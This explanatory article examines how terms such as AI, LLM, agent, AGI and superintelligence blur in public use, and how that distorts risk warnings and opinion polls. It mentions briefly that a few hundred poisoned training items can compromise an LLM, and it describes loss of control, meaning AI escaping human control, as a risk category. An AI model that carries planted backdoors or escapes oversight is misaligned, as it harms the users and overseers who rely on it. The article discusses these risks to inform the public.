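# Public Confusion over AI Terms and Its Effect on Risk Communication

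## What do the main AI terms mean, and why do they blur?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the umbrella term for computer systems that do tasks thought to need intelligence, from spam filters to chatbots. Narrower or more speculative terms include "generative AI", "large language model", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" and "deepfake". Researchers, companies, journalists, lawmakers and the public use these words in different senses, often without noticing. The differences matter most in risk communication, the exchange of information about a danger so that people can judge it and decide what to do, because most public warnings about AI use these terms. If the speaker and the listener have different systems in mind, the listener may fear the wrong danger or ignore the one the speaker meant.

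### The vocabulary

| Term | Working definition | Everyday example | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Computer systems that do tasks thought to need intelligence | The route planner in a car's satnav | Contains everything below |
| Machine learning | Methods by which a system finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote | An email spam filter | Inside AI |
| Generative AI | AI that produces text, images, sound or video | An image generator such as Midjourney | Inside machine learning, as companies now build it |
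| Large language model (LLM) | A system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next | The GPT model inside ChatGPT | Inside generative AI |
| Chatbot | A program that answers people in conversation | ChatGPT | A kind of product; most now run on an LLM |
| AI agent | A system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools, with limited supervision | An assistant that compares flights and books one | Most new ones have an LLM at the core; some contain none |
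| Frontier model | One of the most capable AI models of its time | The newest model in a top-price chatbot subscription | A rank; LLMs hold most of the places |

Machine learning differs from the rest of AI in where its rules come from. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the AI that armed forces use, gives the example of decision-support software, which sifts information for a commander. The term AI covers both the programs that engineers built from hand-written decision trees, starting in the 1970s, and newer versions that learn patterns from large volumes of data.

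The terms "chatbot", "agent" and "frontier model" classify AI systems by different criteria. "Chatbot" describes how people use a program, whatever is inside it. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist with hand-written rules and learned nothing, while ChatGPT uses an LLM. An agent differs from a chatbot in what it does after it has understood a request. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI in smaller companies, distinguishes a chatbot, which answers a question, from a "copilot", which helps a person inside a task, and an agentic system, which can look up the evidence, draft the reply, open a ticket, ask for approval and record the outcome. "Frontier model" describes how advanced a model is compared with others at the time. GPT-5 was near the front in 2025, and newer models have since passed it, though GPT-5 itself has not changed.

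Official documents also often use the term "general-purpose AI". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, defines it as AI that can do a wide variety of tasks. This includes LLMs, but also image and video generators, robot controllers and systems that predict protein structures. Readers who think the term refers only to chatbots will interpret findings about general-purpose AI too narrowly.

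Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed level of AI that matches humans at most mental tasks, though definitions differ. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. A deepfake is a realistic image, sound or video of a person faked with AI, although many people use the word for any fake.

### Where the name came from, and the AI effect

The umbrella term "artificial intelligence" is older than nearly everything it now covers. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) sought support for a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Their topics, which would still fit a research proposal today,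 included language, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. They defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, a definition Nilsson (2012) quotes in *John McCarthy*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences.

John McCarthy, the Dartmouth mathematician who took the lead in writing the proposal, gave two accounts of the name. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he said, "I had to call it something." Elsewhere he wrote that he had wanted to avoid association with "cybernetics", the study of feedback and control in machines and living things, and with its founder, Norbert Wiener. Mishra (2024) adds in *What's in a name?* that McCarthy feared Wiener would dominate a meeting labelled as cybernetics. The two accounts are compatible, and neither describes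 McCarthy choosing the phrase because it marked off a definite class of machine.

The 1955 definition depends on what people would call intelligent, and people change their minds about a task once a machine can do it. Researchers call this the AI effect. AI100's *Defining AI*, which a Stanford University study panel wrote in 2016, describes a cycle in which AI introduces a new technology, people get used to it and stop thinking of it as AI, and something newer takes over the name. Chess is the standard example. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes how playing chess well counted as a sign of intelligence until engines beat the masters by mechanically searching through possible moves, after which most people dropped the test. The same paper also cites the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. Modern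 LLMs have in effect passed it, and it is no longer the gold standard.

The AI effect need not be a mistake. People may have learned from chess engines that strong chess takes less general understanding than they had supposed. The opposite tendency, the ELIZA effect, is to imagine intelligence in a program that has very little. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) treats the two as mirror images and finds that Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, expected experts to explain machine intelligence away and ordinary users to see it too readily.

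The public has no clear minimum standard for what counts as "AI". People stop using the term for useful, dull systems as they age, as may happen with satnavs. Meanwhile, since about 2010, marketing has extended the term to more products, which may include even toothbrushes. According to *AI as IA* (2025), "AI" has become a buzzword that everyone now wants to be associated with.

### Four ways the words blur

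People most often blur AI terms by using an umbrella term to mean one of its members. "AI makes things up" is true of LLMs, which can state falsehoods fluently, but it doesn't apply to a route planner. Wood and colleagues object to the same habit in military debate, where critics who write about "AI" may mean target selection, drone swarms, maintenance schedules or paperwork. They argue for precision because these systems have different faults. Nearly all LLMs learn partly from text scraped off the internet, where an adversary can plant poisoned data, and as few as 250 poisoned items can be enough to compromise a system. A decision tree that an engineer wrote by hand isn't vulnerable to this, though it has faults of its own. They conclude that researchers and policymakers should avoid the word "AI" as far as they can and name the system they mean.

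The software developer Simon Willison (2024) argued the other side in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*. Most people do not know what "LLM" means, he wrote, so a writer who insists on the term must define it every time. Two days later he called the post clumsily written and replaced it with a second one, but his practical point still holds. The two positions address different readers. A drafting committee can work with "computer vision system", while a newspaper probably has to say "AI" and then briefly specify which kind. The surveys discussed next bear on how many readers would otherwise picture a chatbot.

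Terms also blur when their thresholds move as systems improve. "Frontier model" does this by design, since newer models will replace the ones at today's frontier. Defining a term by a fixed number creates a different problem, because the number goes out of date. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a terminology review by the Institute for Law and AI, gives an example. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, so the same term kept covering a different class of machines.

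People also choose terms for their appeal. McCarthy's avoidance of "cybernetics" was a mild case. More recently, vendors have presented "agentic AI" as something new. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) examines whether the industry has simply renamed what computer scientists had long called intelligent agents and multiagent systems, though it acknowledges that many firms use the older terms properly. Willison quotes a harsher view from the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz, who says marketers and executives like the label "AI" because lay people misunderstand it and investors who half-remember science fiction will assume large profits. Lefkowitz adds that much of the deception is unintentional, because a company gains little by insisting on "machine learning" when its whole sector says "AI". Governments also rename things. Since 29 September 2026, the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence"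 for everything the law calls artificial intelligence, including spam filters.

Finally, specialists disagree among themselves. The LawAI review collected 101 definitions for 69 terms for advanced AI, leaving aside the older argument over "AI" itself. That is about one and a half definitions per term, so the totals mostly show how many terms the field has coined. The review sorted the terms into four families, according to whether they describe the form of a system, the scientific route to building it, its effects on society or its dangerous capabilities. The confusion comes from how people use the terms. LawAI found that writers often treat "foundation model" (a large model on which others build applications), "generative AI" and "frontier AI" as interchangeable, and that "AGI", "strong AI" and "human-level AI" suffer most from inconsistent use. It also cites Krafft and colleagues, who found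 that AI researchers favour definitions about technical function and policymakers favour definitions about resemblance to humans, which may incline policymakers towards future threats.

Published definitions of "agent" differ. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) compares three of them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a system in which an LLM directs its own process and its use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, requires only that an LLM decide an application's control flow, meaning which step the program takes next. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, defines an agent as software that can reason and do specific business tasks with generative AI. A customer-service program that uses an LLM only to choose which form to send you would be an agent under LangChain's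 definition but probably not under Anthropic's. Usage varies even more outside industry. Bent found two papers at one conference with "agent" in their titles, one about LLMs cooperating on medical decisions and the other about simulated players that learn hide and seek.

Bent's own proposal sets three minimum requirements: a lasting and measurable effect on the environment, pursuit of a goal through several planned steps, and memory of the state of things that persists between interactions. A basic chatbot does not meet them. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that no definition of agentic AI is generally accepted, though Singapore's government framework offers a working one. Bent expects such disputes to spread from researchers to the public and into policy, and gives one example, in which a nonprofit group wrote its own definition and policy writers had already begun to cite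 it.

### Two kinds of danger, and what a warning needs

The terms for AI's dangers blur in the same ways. Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as fraud, fake sexual images, bias and harm to vulnerable chatbot users. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass casualties or escapes human control; existential risk is the extreme case, human extinction or permanent loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Its assessment in February 2026 was that the systems of the time could not yet do this but were improving in relevant abilities. The evidence for fraud and fake images comes from recorded cases, while the evidence for the dangers of future systems comes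 from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

The same LLM might help a fraudster write emails and, if its safeguards failed, help a novice with a biological weapon, so the risks do not divide neatly between current and future AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks by cause, so both come under "malicious use". Its third group, "systemic risks", includes lost jobs and weakened human autonomy, whereas the European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A journalist who quotes both documents accurately in one article can still misreport what the phrase means in either.

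Scholars of AI have noticed the split in popular stories too. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020. The interviewees described two kinds of negative story: the "existentially spectacular", where machines surpass humanity and take over, and the "individually threatening", where AI endangers a person's livelihood or safety. They thought the extremes crowded out stories about ordinary uses. These are insiders' opinions, gathered by researchers at British universities, and the study did not count actual stories.

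Not every loose use of a word is a problem. The Stanford panel thought that the lack of an agreed definition had probably helped the field of AI to grow, because researchers got on with the work. LawAI makes a similar point about policy, noting that governments have environmental and energy policies even though people argue over the boundaries of "the environment" and "energy". Drivers will take the same turning whether or not they call the satnav AI, so that vagueness is harmless.

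Conflation means treating two different things as one because they share a word, and it does harm when it changes a judgement. For example, a patient who has read that "AI" invents facts might refuse a hospital program that flags suspicious scans, even though the finding was about LLMs and the scan program has a different error rate. Conflation can also lead to misplaced trust, as when someone follows a chatbot's medical advice because "AI" has matched doctors at reading scans. Readers can check for this mistake by replacing "AI" with the name of the specific system and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

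Wood and colleagues believe that conflation will lead, at worst, to rules that are "unworkable or downright foolish". They base this on the variety of systems and do not document a rule that went wrong because of conflation, so for now it is a plausible prediction.

Because people must act on a warning, it has to tell them more than a definition does. They need to know who is at risk, from what, how likely the harm is, and when it might come. "AI is dangerous" tells them none of this. "Criminals are using generative AI to make fake sexual images of real people" tells them who is at risk, from what, and that it is happening now, but not how likely the harm is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systematic data on how common such abuse is remain limited. With loss of control, potentially everyone is at risk, and the danger comes from a system more capable than those in public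 use when the experts wrote. Expert estimates of how likely loss of control is, and when it might happen, span a wide range. A speaker can state that range separately from the figures on fraud.

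## What do people have in mind when they hear "AI"?

When people hear a warning about "AI", they already picture some system, and in the United States it is most often a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and asked for "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". People answered in a few words of their own, which Pew sorted into categories. Of those surveyed, 29% named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, 7% mentioned images and videos, and 6% mentioned generative AI or LLMs.

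Those four categories cover only half the answers. Another 4% of people named the internet or technology in general, 4% gave a negative opinion of AI instead of a type, and 3% said search engines. Virtual assistants, news and social media accounted for 2% each. Seven more categories accounted for 1% each, including medicine, customer service and scams. AI agents, driverless cars and schoolwork each accounted for less than half a percent. Answers that fitted none of Pew's categories made up 16%, and 8% of people gave no answer, a group that includes those who told a telephone interviewer they didn't know.

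Generative AI is the most common meaning of "AI" in America, but only 42% of people think of it first, counting those who answered with chatbots, images or LLMs. The true figure is probably a little higher, since some who said "search engines" may have meant the AI summaries at the top of the results. Only 1% thought first of scams, but the question's wording discourages that answer because a scam is a use of AI, not a type of it. First thoughts also don't show everything people count as AI, since someone who writes "ChatGPT" may know that a spam filter is AI too.

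Question wording may also explain why British results look more negative. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), draws on 4,947 online interviews from July and August 2024 and finds that negative ideas dominate what people associate with AI. Pew asked people for a "type", which prompts them to name a product, and few will answer with a feeling.

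The share of Americans who told Pew they had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, to 48% in February 2026, while the share who had heard nothing fell from 15% to 3%. Chatbots were less familiar, and 13% had heard nothing about them. About one adult in ten has therefore heard of AI but not of chatbots like ChatGPT, and must picture something else when they hear the term.

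*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) cites a British survey by Cave and colleagues which suggested that a quarter of the population conflated AI with robots. Comparing that figure with Pew's 8% can't establish a decline, because the two surveys asked different questions in different countries. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021), a review of surveys from around the world, found that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI in human terms.

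### Which technologies people count as AI

Researchers can also show people a technology and ask whether it uses AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 2,000 US adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. They gave each person one of four terms at random ("artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which of ten applications used it. They deliberately left the terms undefined to learn what people already understood. All ten applications used AI or machine learning.

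Among survey respondents given the term "AI", 64% selected social robots, 63% virtual assistants such as Siri, 56% driverless cars, 55% smart speakers and 54% drones that fly themselves. Fewer than half selected Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon. Respondents were more likely to recognise AI in technologies that talk or move than in software that works unseen inside a website.

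Zhang and Dafoe offer three explanations for why people didn't identify some products as using AI. People may not have known that these products use it. The AI effect may have made familiar products stop seeming like AI. Some people may also not have been paying attention, and there is good evidence for this. Among those given the term "robotics", only 68% ticked industrial robots and 62% social robots, although both items had "robots" in the name. In the study's statistical appendix, the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, people who hurried through the survey ticked fewer items. The raw figures therefore exaggerate how little people knew. Still, people given the term "automation" ticked about one more item on average than those given "AI". Those given "machine learning" ticked about as many as those given "AI", which suggests that people did not think of it as the narrower term.

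Gustafson, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans View AI Tools*, report that only six in ten Americans called chatbots, virtual assistants and conversational humanoid robots examples of AI. They suggest that people may reserve the label for technology that does not exist yet. The AI effect probably doesn't explain this result, because chatbots were still fairly new in 2024 and their makers widely marketed them as AI. Careless box-ticking of the kind Zhang and Dafoe found could produce a similar figure. Pew's 2026 answers also count against the idea, since people first named the most familiar AI product of the time.

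The public and specialists still differ over uses of AI that people do not see. iHeart's *AI Poll Finds Most People Don’t Realize They’re Using It* (2025) reports a Gallup and Telescope survey estimating that 99% of Americans had used an AI-enabled product in the previous week and that about two-thirds did not realise it. The second figure depends on what the pollsters counted as AI-enabled. People who take "AI" to mean a chatbot, and who have not opened one all week, are answering honestly when they say they used no AI.

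This gap matters more for some present harms than for others. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a survey of the British public, found that 61% had heard of LLMs such as ChatGPT, but only 24% had heard of tools that assess how likely a person is to repay a loan. Bias in such a tool can lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage. If a warning about "bias in AI" doesn't name the tool, most readers will think of a chatbot that says something offensive.

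### How people think chatbots work

People can picture the right product without knowing how it works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and included a short multiple-choice quiz. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the data they published.

| Question | Chose the right answer | Most common wrong answer |
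|---|---|---|
| What do AI chatbots do? | 86% (write and answer questions with text) | Play video games, or control robots (5% each) |
| How does AI learn to write? | 39% (it read huge amounts of text) | Programmers wrote down rules (33%) |
| What is AI doing when it answers? | 28% (guessing the next words from patterns) | Looking up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
| What is a "hallucination"? | 51% (the AI makes things up) | The AI creates images in its mind (21%) |

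The most striking result is in the third row, where 28% of the public answered correctly, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. People were not guessing blindly, though. They favored the database explanation, which is reasonable for anyone who has used a search engine. Another 21% thought the program followed a script of prewritten responses, as ELIZA more or less did, and 6% believed that a person in the background writes each answer.

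Using chatbots didn't help. Among regular users, 27% chose the right answer and 44% chose the database. Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer and show links to what they found, so users who have seen this have some grounds for saying that the program looks things up. They are wrong, though, to think that it looks up an "exact answer". Someone who believes in a database of exact answers will take a confident reply as a retrieved fact, and Mishra reasonably worries that they will trust it too much.

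Mishra goes too far when he concludes from the 51% in the fourth row that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. The quiz asked what "hallucination" means, and people can know that chatbots get things wrong without knowing the term. Pew's survey supports this. Among adults who don't use chatbots, 45% gave distrust of the information as a major reason and another 30% as a minor one. Non-users also did about as well as users on the hallucination question, at 52% and 49%.

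People know the technical names less well than the products. YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans on 7 April 2026 what "LLM" stands for, after telling them that tools like ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Of these, 34% knew, 48% were unsure, and nearly one in five answered wrongly. The share who knew fell with age, from 60% of Generation Z to 18% of baby boomers. Among people who use AI daily, 41% knew, but they made up only 18% of the sample, around 180 people, so the margin of error on that figure is about seven points and their lead over everyone else may be slight.

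*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reported that 52% of American adults used LLMs. A year later, a smaller share could say what the initials meant. Willison's point therefore applies to about two in three American readers, who would need the term explained.

"AGI" is even more obscure, although the evidence is thin. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes asking 38 people at NeurIPS, the largest gathering of AI researchers, in late 2024 what the letters stood for. Only 63% knew. Wrong guesses included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence". With only 38 people, the true figure could easily be 15 points higher or lower, and the sample wasn't random. Street interviews suggested that the share of ordinary Americans who knew would round down to zero, so the blogger's national poll described superhuman AI instead of using the term. This evidence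 suggests that few people would understand company announcements that mention AGI without explaining it.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Most people say they understand AI. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,128 US citizens in the same month as the Searchlight quiz, and 62% said they understood what AI is either "a great deal" (16%) or "a fair amount" (46%). By comparison, only 28% of respondents to the Searchlight quiz knew how a chatbot produces an answer.

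The comparison is not quite fair, because the two surveys measured different things, and a person can understand what AI is without being able to explain how it works. The British tracker gives a better view of the gap because it asked both kinds of question in one survey. UKAuthority's *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI* reports that 15% said they could explain AI in detail and 55% that they could explain it in part. In the same survey, seven in ten said they knew little or nothing about how AI systems are trained. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least four in ten British adults online feel able to explain AI at least partly but also say they know little or nothing about how it is trained. These are people's own ratings, and a quiz might well have found that they knew less.

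Confidence also varies by age, but age differences in knowledge only partly match. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 34% of adults under 30 said they understood AI "a great deal", compared with 5% of those over 65. Mishra found that Generation Z was most often right about how AI learns to write. Frequent users also did better on that question, but frequency of use made no difference to answers about what a chatbot does when it replies.

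Organisations that publish polls sometimes present how much people think they know about AI as how much they actually know. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, asked Americans to rate their own knowledge on a scale from none to expert, then reported the result under a heading which stated that most Americans have a basic or working knowledge of AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks how much people "feel" they know, and its report stays closer to that wording. In March 2026 about 45% said a great deal or a good amount, compared with 47% a year earlier, so people felt no better informed after a year of heavy news coverage and new products.

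High self-ratings make warnings harder to write, because readers who feel they know what AI is have little reason to pay attention to the sentence that explains which kind is meant.

### What this does to a poll

Most opinion polls ask about "AI" and let each person decide what that covers. In August 2026, for example, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults for their overall view of "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". If people picture different things, the overall result mixes opinions about all of them, and it can change when what people picture changes.

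Worry about AI can rise in polls because more people picture a robot when they hear the term, even if nobody's opinion of any particular kind of AI has changed. Suppose, using invented figures, that everyone who hears "AI" pictures either a chatbot or a robot, and that 60% of those who picture a chatbot are worried, compared with 90% of those who picture a robot. If 10% of the public pictures a robot, a poll will find 63% worried (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 90). If a successful film about killer robots then raises that share to 20%, and nobody changes their mind about chatbots or robots, the poll will find 66% worried (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90). Newspapers will report that worry about AI has risen by three points.

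The rise equals the growth in the robot group multiplied by the gap in worry between the groups, here 0.10 × 30 = 3 points. The total can rise even when people become less worried about each machine. If worry also falls to 58% in the chatbot group and 88% in the robot group, then with the robot group at 20%, the poll shows 64%, a rise of one point.

Robots probably distort real polls less than this suggests, because only 8% of Pew's respondents named them. If picturing robots rather than chatbots raised worry by 30 points, and all of those people switched to picturing chatbots, overall worry would fall by 2.4 points, not far outside the survey's margin of error of 1.6. The arrival of chatbots is a bigger problem for long-term trends. Pew didn't ask people for their first association with AI until 2026, so its data can't show what they pictured in 2022, but hardly anyone can have been picturing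 ChatGPT before it came out. If a quarter of the public switched from picturing something else to picturing chatbots, and that changed their level of worry by 20 points, overall worry would shift by five points for that reason alone.

One objection to this example is that people may think of *The Terminator* because AI already frightens them, in which case a growing robot group would be a sign of real alarm. Pew's data could partly test this, because the same 5,119 people said what first came to mind and whether AI's effect on society over the next 20 years would be positive (16%) or negative (40%). About 400 of them named robots, which is enough to detect a 30-point gap in views between them and everyone else, but not to show whether the image or the worry came first. Some older evidence suggests that the gap may be small on some questions. When Zhang and Dafoe asked whether AI, robots,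 or both need careful management, the choice of word made no measurable difference, and 82% agreed overall. But that statement is easy to agree with, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

Pollsters sometimes combine robots and AI in their questions. In its 2025 survey on the most likely causes of human extinction, YouGov offered "Robots / artificial intelligence" as a single choice, which 16% picked. The older Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence scale, which Liang and Lee built from four questions in a US survey of fears, has two items about robots and two about AI. Someone who is terrified of robots but relaxed about AI gets a middling score, and so does someone who feels the reverse.

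The verb in a survey question can affect the answers, as well as the noun. In February 2026 Pew asked how often people "interact with" AI, and 51% said at least once a day. In April YouGov asked how often they "use" any form of AI tools, with chatbots, recommendation systems, voice assistants and agents as examples, and 18% said daily. The polls also used different panels and answer scales, so the wording cannot explain the whole gap. But a person can interact with AI by reading an AI summary in search results, and may not think of that as using AI.

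### Whether a definition helps

An obvious remedy is to tell people what "AI" means before asking about it. Until 2026, Pew's question on awareness explained that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. In February 2026 Pew dropped the explanation and asked only how much people had heard or read about artificial intelligence. The share who had heard a lot was 47% in June 2025 and 48% in February 2026. This is only weak evidence that definitions don't matter, because a real change in awareness over those eight months could have hidden an effect of the wording. Awareness is also easy to ask about, and dropping the definition might affect answers to a question on worry differently.

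The way a survey defines AI can affect what respondents picture. Pew's old examples, speech and pictures, suggest a voice assistant or a photo app. Quinnipiac's current question describes technology that lets computers do human tasks "such as creating text, images, and making decisions", which sounds like ChatGPT. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, briefs people at length before asking for their views. Its briefing names ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, mentions fake videos that look real, and lists uses from banking to criminal justice. Respondents then share more of the same information, but the pollster has selected it, and their views may no longer match those of a public that never had the briefing.

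Before asking whether people supported developing AI, Zhang and Dafoe gave everyone the same one-line definition, then showed each person five applications drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis. This partly solved the problem, because no single example could shape the whole result. The 41% who supported AI and the 22% who opposed it were reacting, on average, to the full list. The result still depends on which applications were listed, and a list from 2018 would need replacing now.

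Surveys about a particular danger work better without the umbrella term "AI". The Ada Lovelace Institute asks about each technology separately, and about separate uses of the same one: 67% of the British public had used LLMs to search for answers or were open to doing so, but only 53% said the same of help with job applications. Pew took a similar approach to household gadgets in February 2026. It asked people whether they owned a doorbell, explained that some doorbells use AI to recognise a person or a package, named two brands, and only then asked whether theirs did. 18% of adults said they had an AI doorbell. Such questions don't produce a single figure that newspapers can report for how the country feels about AI, which may be why surveys still ask the broad question.

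A pollster who wants to keep the broad question can still measure how the definition affects answers by giving it to only a random half of the sample. Pew already splits its sample this way for other purposes, and in the same survey it asked one half about Claude and the other half about Gemini. Splitting the sample makes the results less precise. Pew's margin of error rises from 1.6 points for the full sample to 2.2 for a group of about 2,600 people, roughly half the sample.

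## Why do "AGI" and "superintelligence" have no settled meaning?

There is no agreed example of AGI or superintelligence, so people have to rely on definitions, and companies, researchers, campaigners and now the US government have each supplied their own. People disagree about whether any existing system amounts to AGI, and until September 2026 "superintelligence" nearly always referred to a machine that nobody had built. Pew could ask Americans about AI doorbells by naming two brands, but pollsters can't do that with either of these terms.

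The term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) began as a way to distinguish general AI systems from specialised ones. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper about nanotechnology and future weapons. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel as the title of a book about building general systems. The distinction didn't require a precise definition. But companies later made AGI a goal, set dates for reaching it and used it as a contract term, and those uses require a way to check whether a system qualifies.

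### Five definitions of AGI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Legg, its chief AGI scientist, have also given definitions in interviews, with different thresholds. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported a fifth definition, from an agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft.

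| Source | What AGI is | What would meet it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | AI does more than half of paid work better than people do | Whether physical work counts |
| *Levels of AGI* | A grid that rates performance and generality separately | At the "competent" level, AI does most mental tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult | Which tasks belong on the list |
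| Hassabis | A system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have | AI matches people across the board, including the inventiveness of great scientists | How to show that no ability is missing |
| Legg's "minimal AGI" | An agent that can do the kinds of mental things people can typically do | Testers look for an ordinary mental task that it fails, and find none | Who is typical, and how long to look |
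| Microsoft and OpenAI, as reported | A system able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Evidence that it can earn the money | Everything about ability |

OpenAI's definition of AGI is stricter than it looks because systems must "outperform" people, not just match them. But it is also looser than it looks, because "systems" is plural. A company could in principle meet the definition with a thousand specialist programs, none able to do another's job, even though it would be odd to call them general.

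*Levels of AGI* grades AI systems on five levels of performance. An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system beats everybody. Morris and colleagues grade narrow systems separately from general ones, so they can call AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, superhuman without calling it general. In 2023 they classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" and judged that no system had yet reached "competent AGI". A journalist could therefore have cited the paper that year to support either "AGI has arrived" or "AGI is still to come".

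The profit test is the strangest of the five. A chatbot of modest ability could meet it by being hugely popular, while a brilliant system whose makers gave it away never would. The test makes more sense as a contract term. Under OpenAI and Microsoft's earlier arrangement, OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology stopped at that point, so Microsoft had good reason to want a numerical threshold. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but the change did not give the public the criteria the panel should use.

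Much of the disagreement is over which human the machine has to match. Legg means an ordinary person, *Levels of AGI* at its "competent" grade uses a skilled worker of average ability, and Hassabis in effect includes Einstein. The definitions also differ over whether abilities or results count. A laboratory test could show that a system can do a job, but OpenAI's charter and the Microsoft terms both point towards economic results, which also depend on price, trust and regulation. Morris and colleagues noticed this problem and judge what a system can do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.

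### What "AGI before 2028" predicts

Three forecasters who all predict "AGI before 2028" could each need a different event to happen by 31 December 2027 to be right.

The first forecast uses Legg's definition of minimal AGI and predicts an agent with no surprising gaps in everyday thinking. Such an agent can learn the rules of a new card game and play passably, follow the plot of a film, fill in an unfamiliar form, and remember next week what someone told it today. Legg has described a two-stage test. The system attempts a large set of ordinary tasks, and if it passes, a team of testers looks for any mental task that people can typically do and it can't. This forecast could come true with little visible effect on employment, since employers pay for many skills that typical people lack and the agent might cost more than a worker.

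The second forecaster uses the definition in OpenAI's charter, so the forecast is about jobs. Whether it comes true may depend on whether physical work, such as plumbing, counts. Suppose, using invented figures, that physical work makes up 40% of the value of all paid work and mental work the other 60%, and that by the end of 2027 AI outperforms people at 80% of the mental work and none of the physical work. If all paid work counts, AI outperforms people at 48% of it (0.8 × 60%), which is just short of "most", and the forecast fails. If only mental work counts, the same AI outperforms people at 80% of it, and the forecast succeeds.

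The third forecaster uses Hassabis's definition of AGI and predicts far more. Hassabis has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By his definition, a system that could prove hard theorems might still not qualify if it stumbled over simple problems or could not keep learning after training. He has complained that existing models are uneven in this way.

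Hassabis's AGI would have every human cognitive ability, including the typical ones Legg's requires, so it can't be more likely than Legg's to exist by a given date. One person might put the chance of "AGI before 2028" at 60%, meaning Legg's version, and another at 20%, meaning Hassabis's, even if they agree about every fact. A newspaper that printed both figures would suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. OpenAI's version doesn't fit neatly into this order. Specialist programs might together outperform people at most paid work before any single agent could do everything an ordinary person does, or such an agent might come first and only equal people at their jobs.

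Most of the general public probably could not say what "AGI" stands for, let alone how its definitions differ. The people most exposed to the confusion are those, such as investors, officials and journalists, who know the term but may not realise that it has several definitions.

### What "superintelligence" meant before the order

"Superintelligence" had a more stable history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did most to spread the term, applied it to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". His definition included machines that think like a person but much faster, combine many lesser minds, or reason in ways that people can't. It excluded chess programs, his own example, because they are better than people at only one thing.

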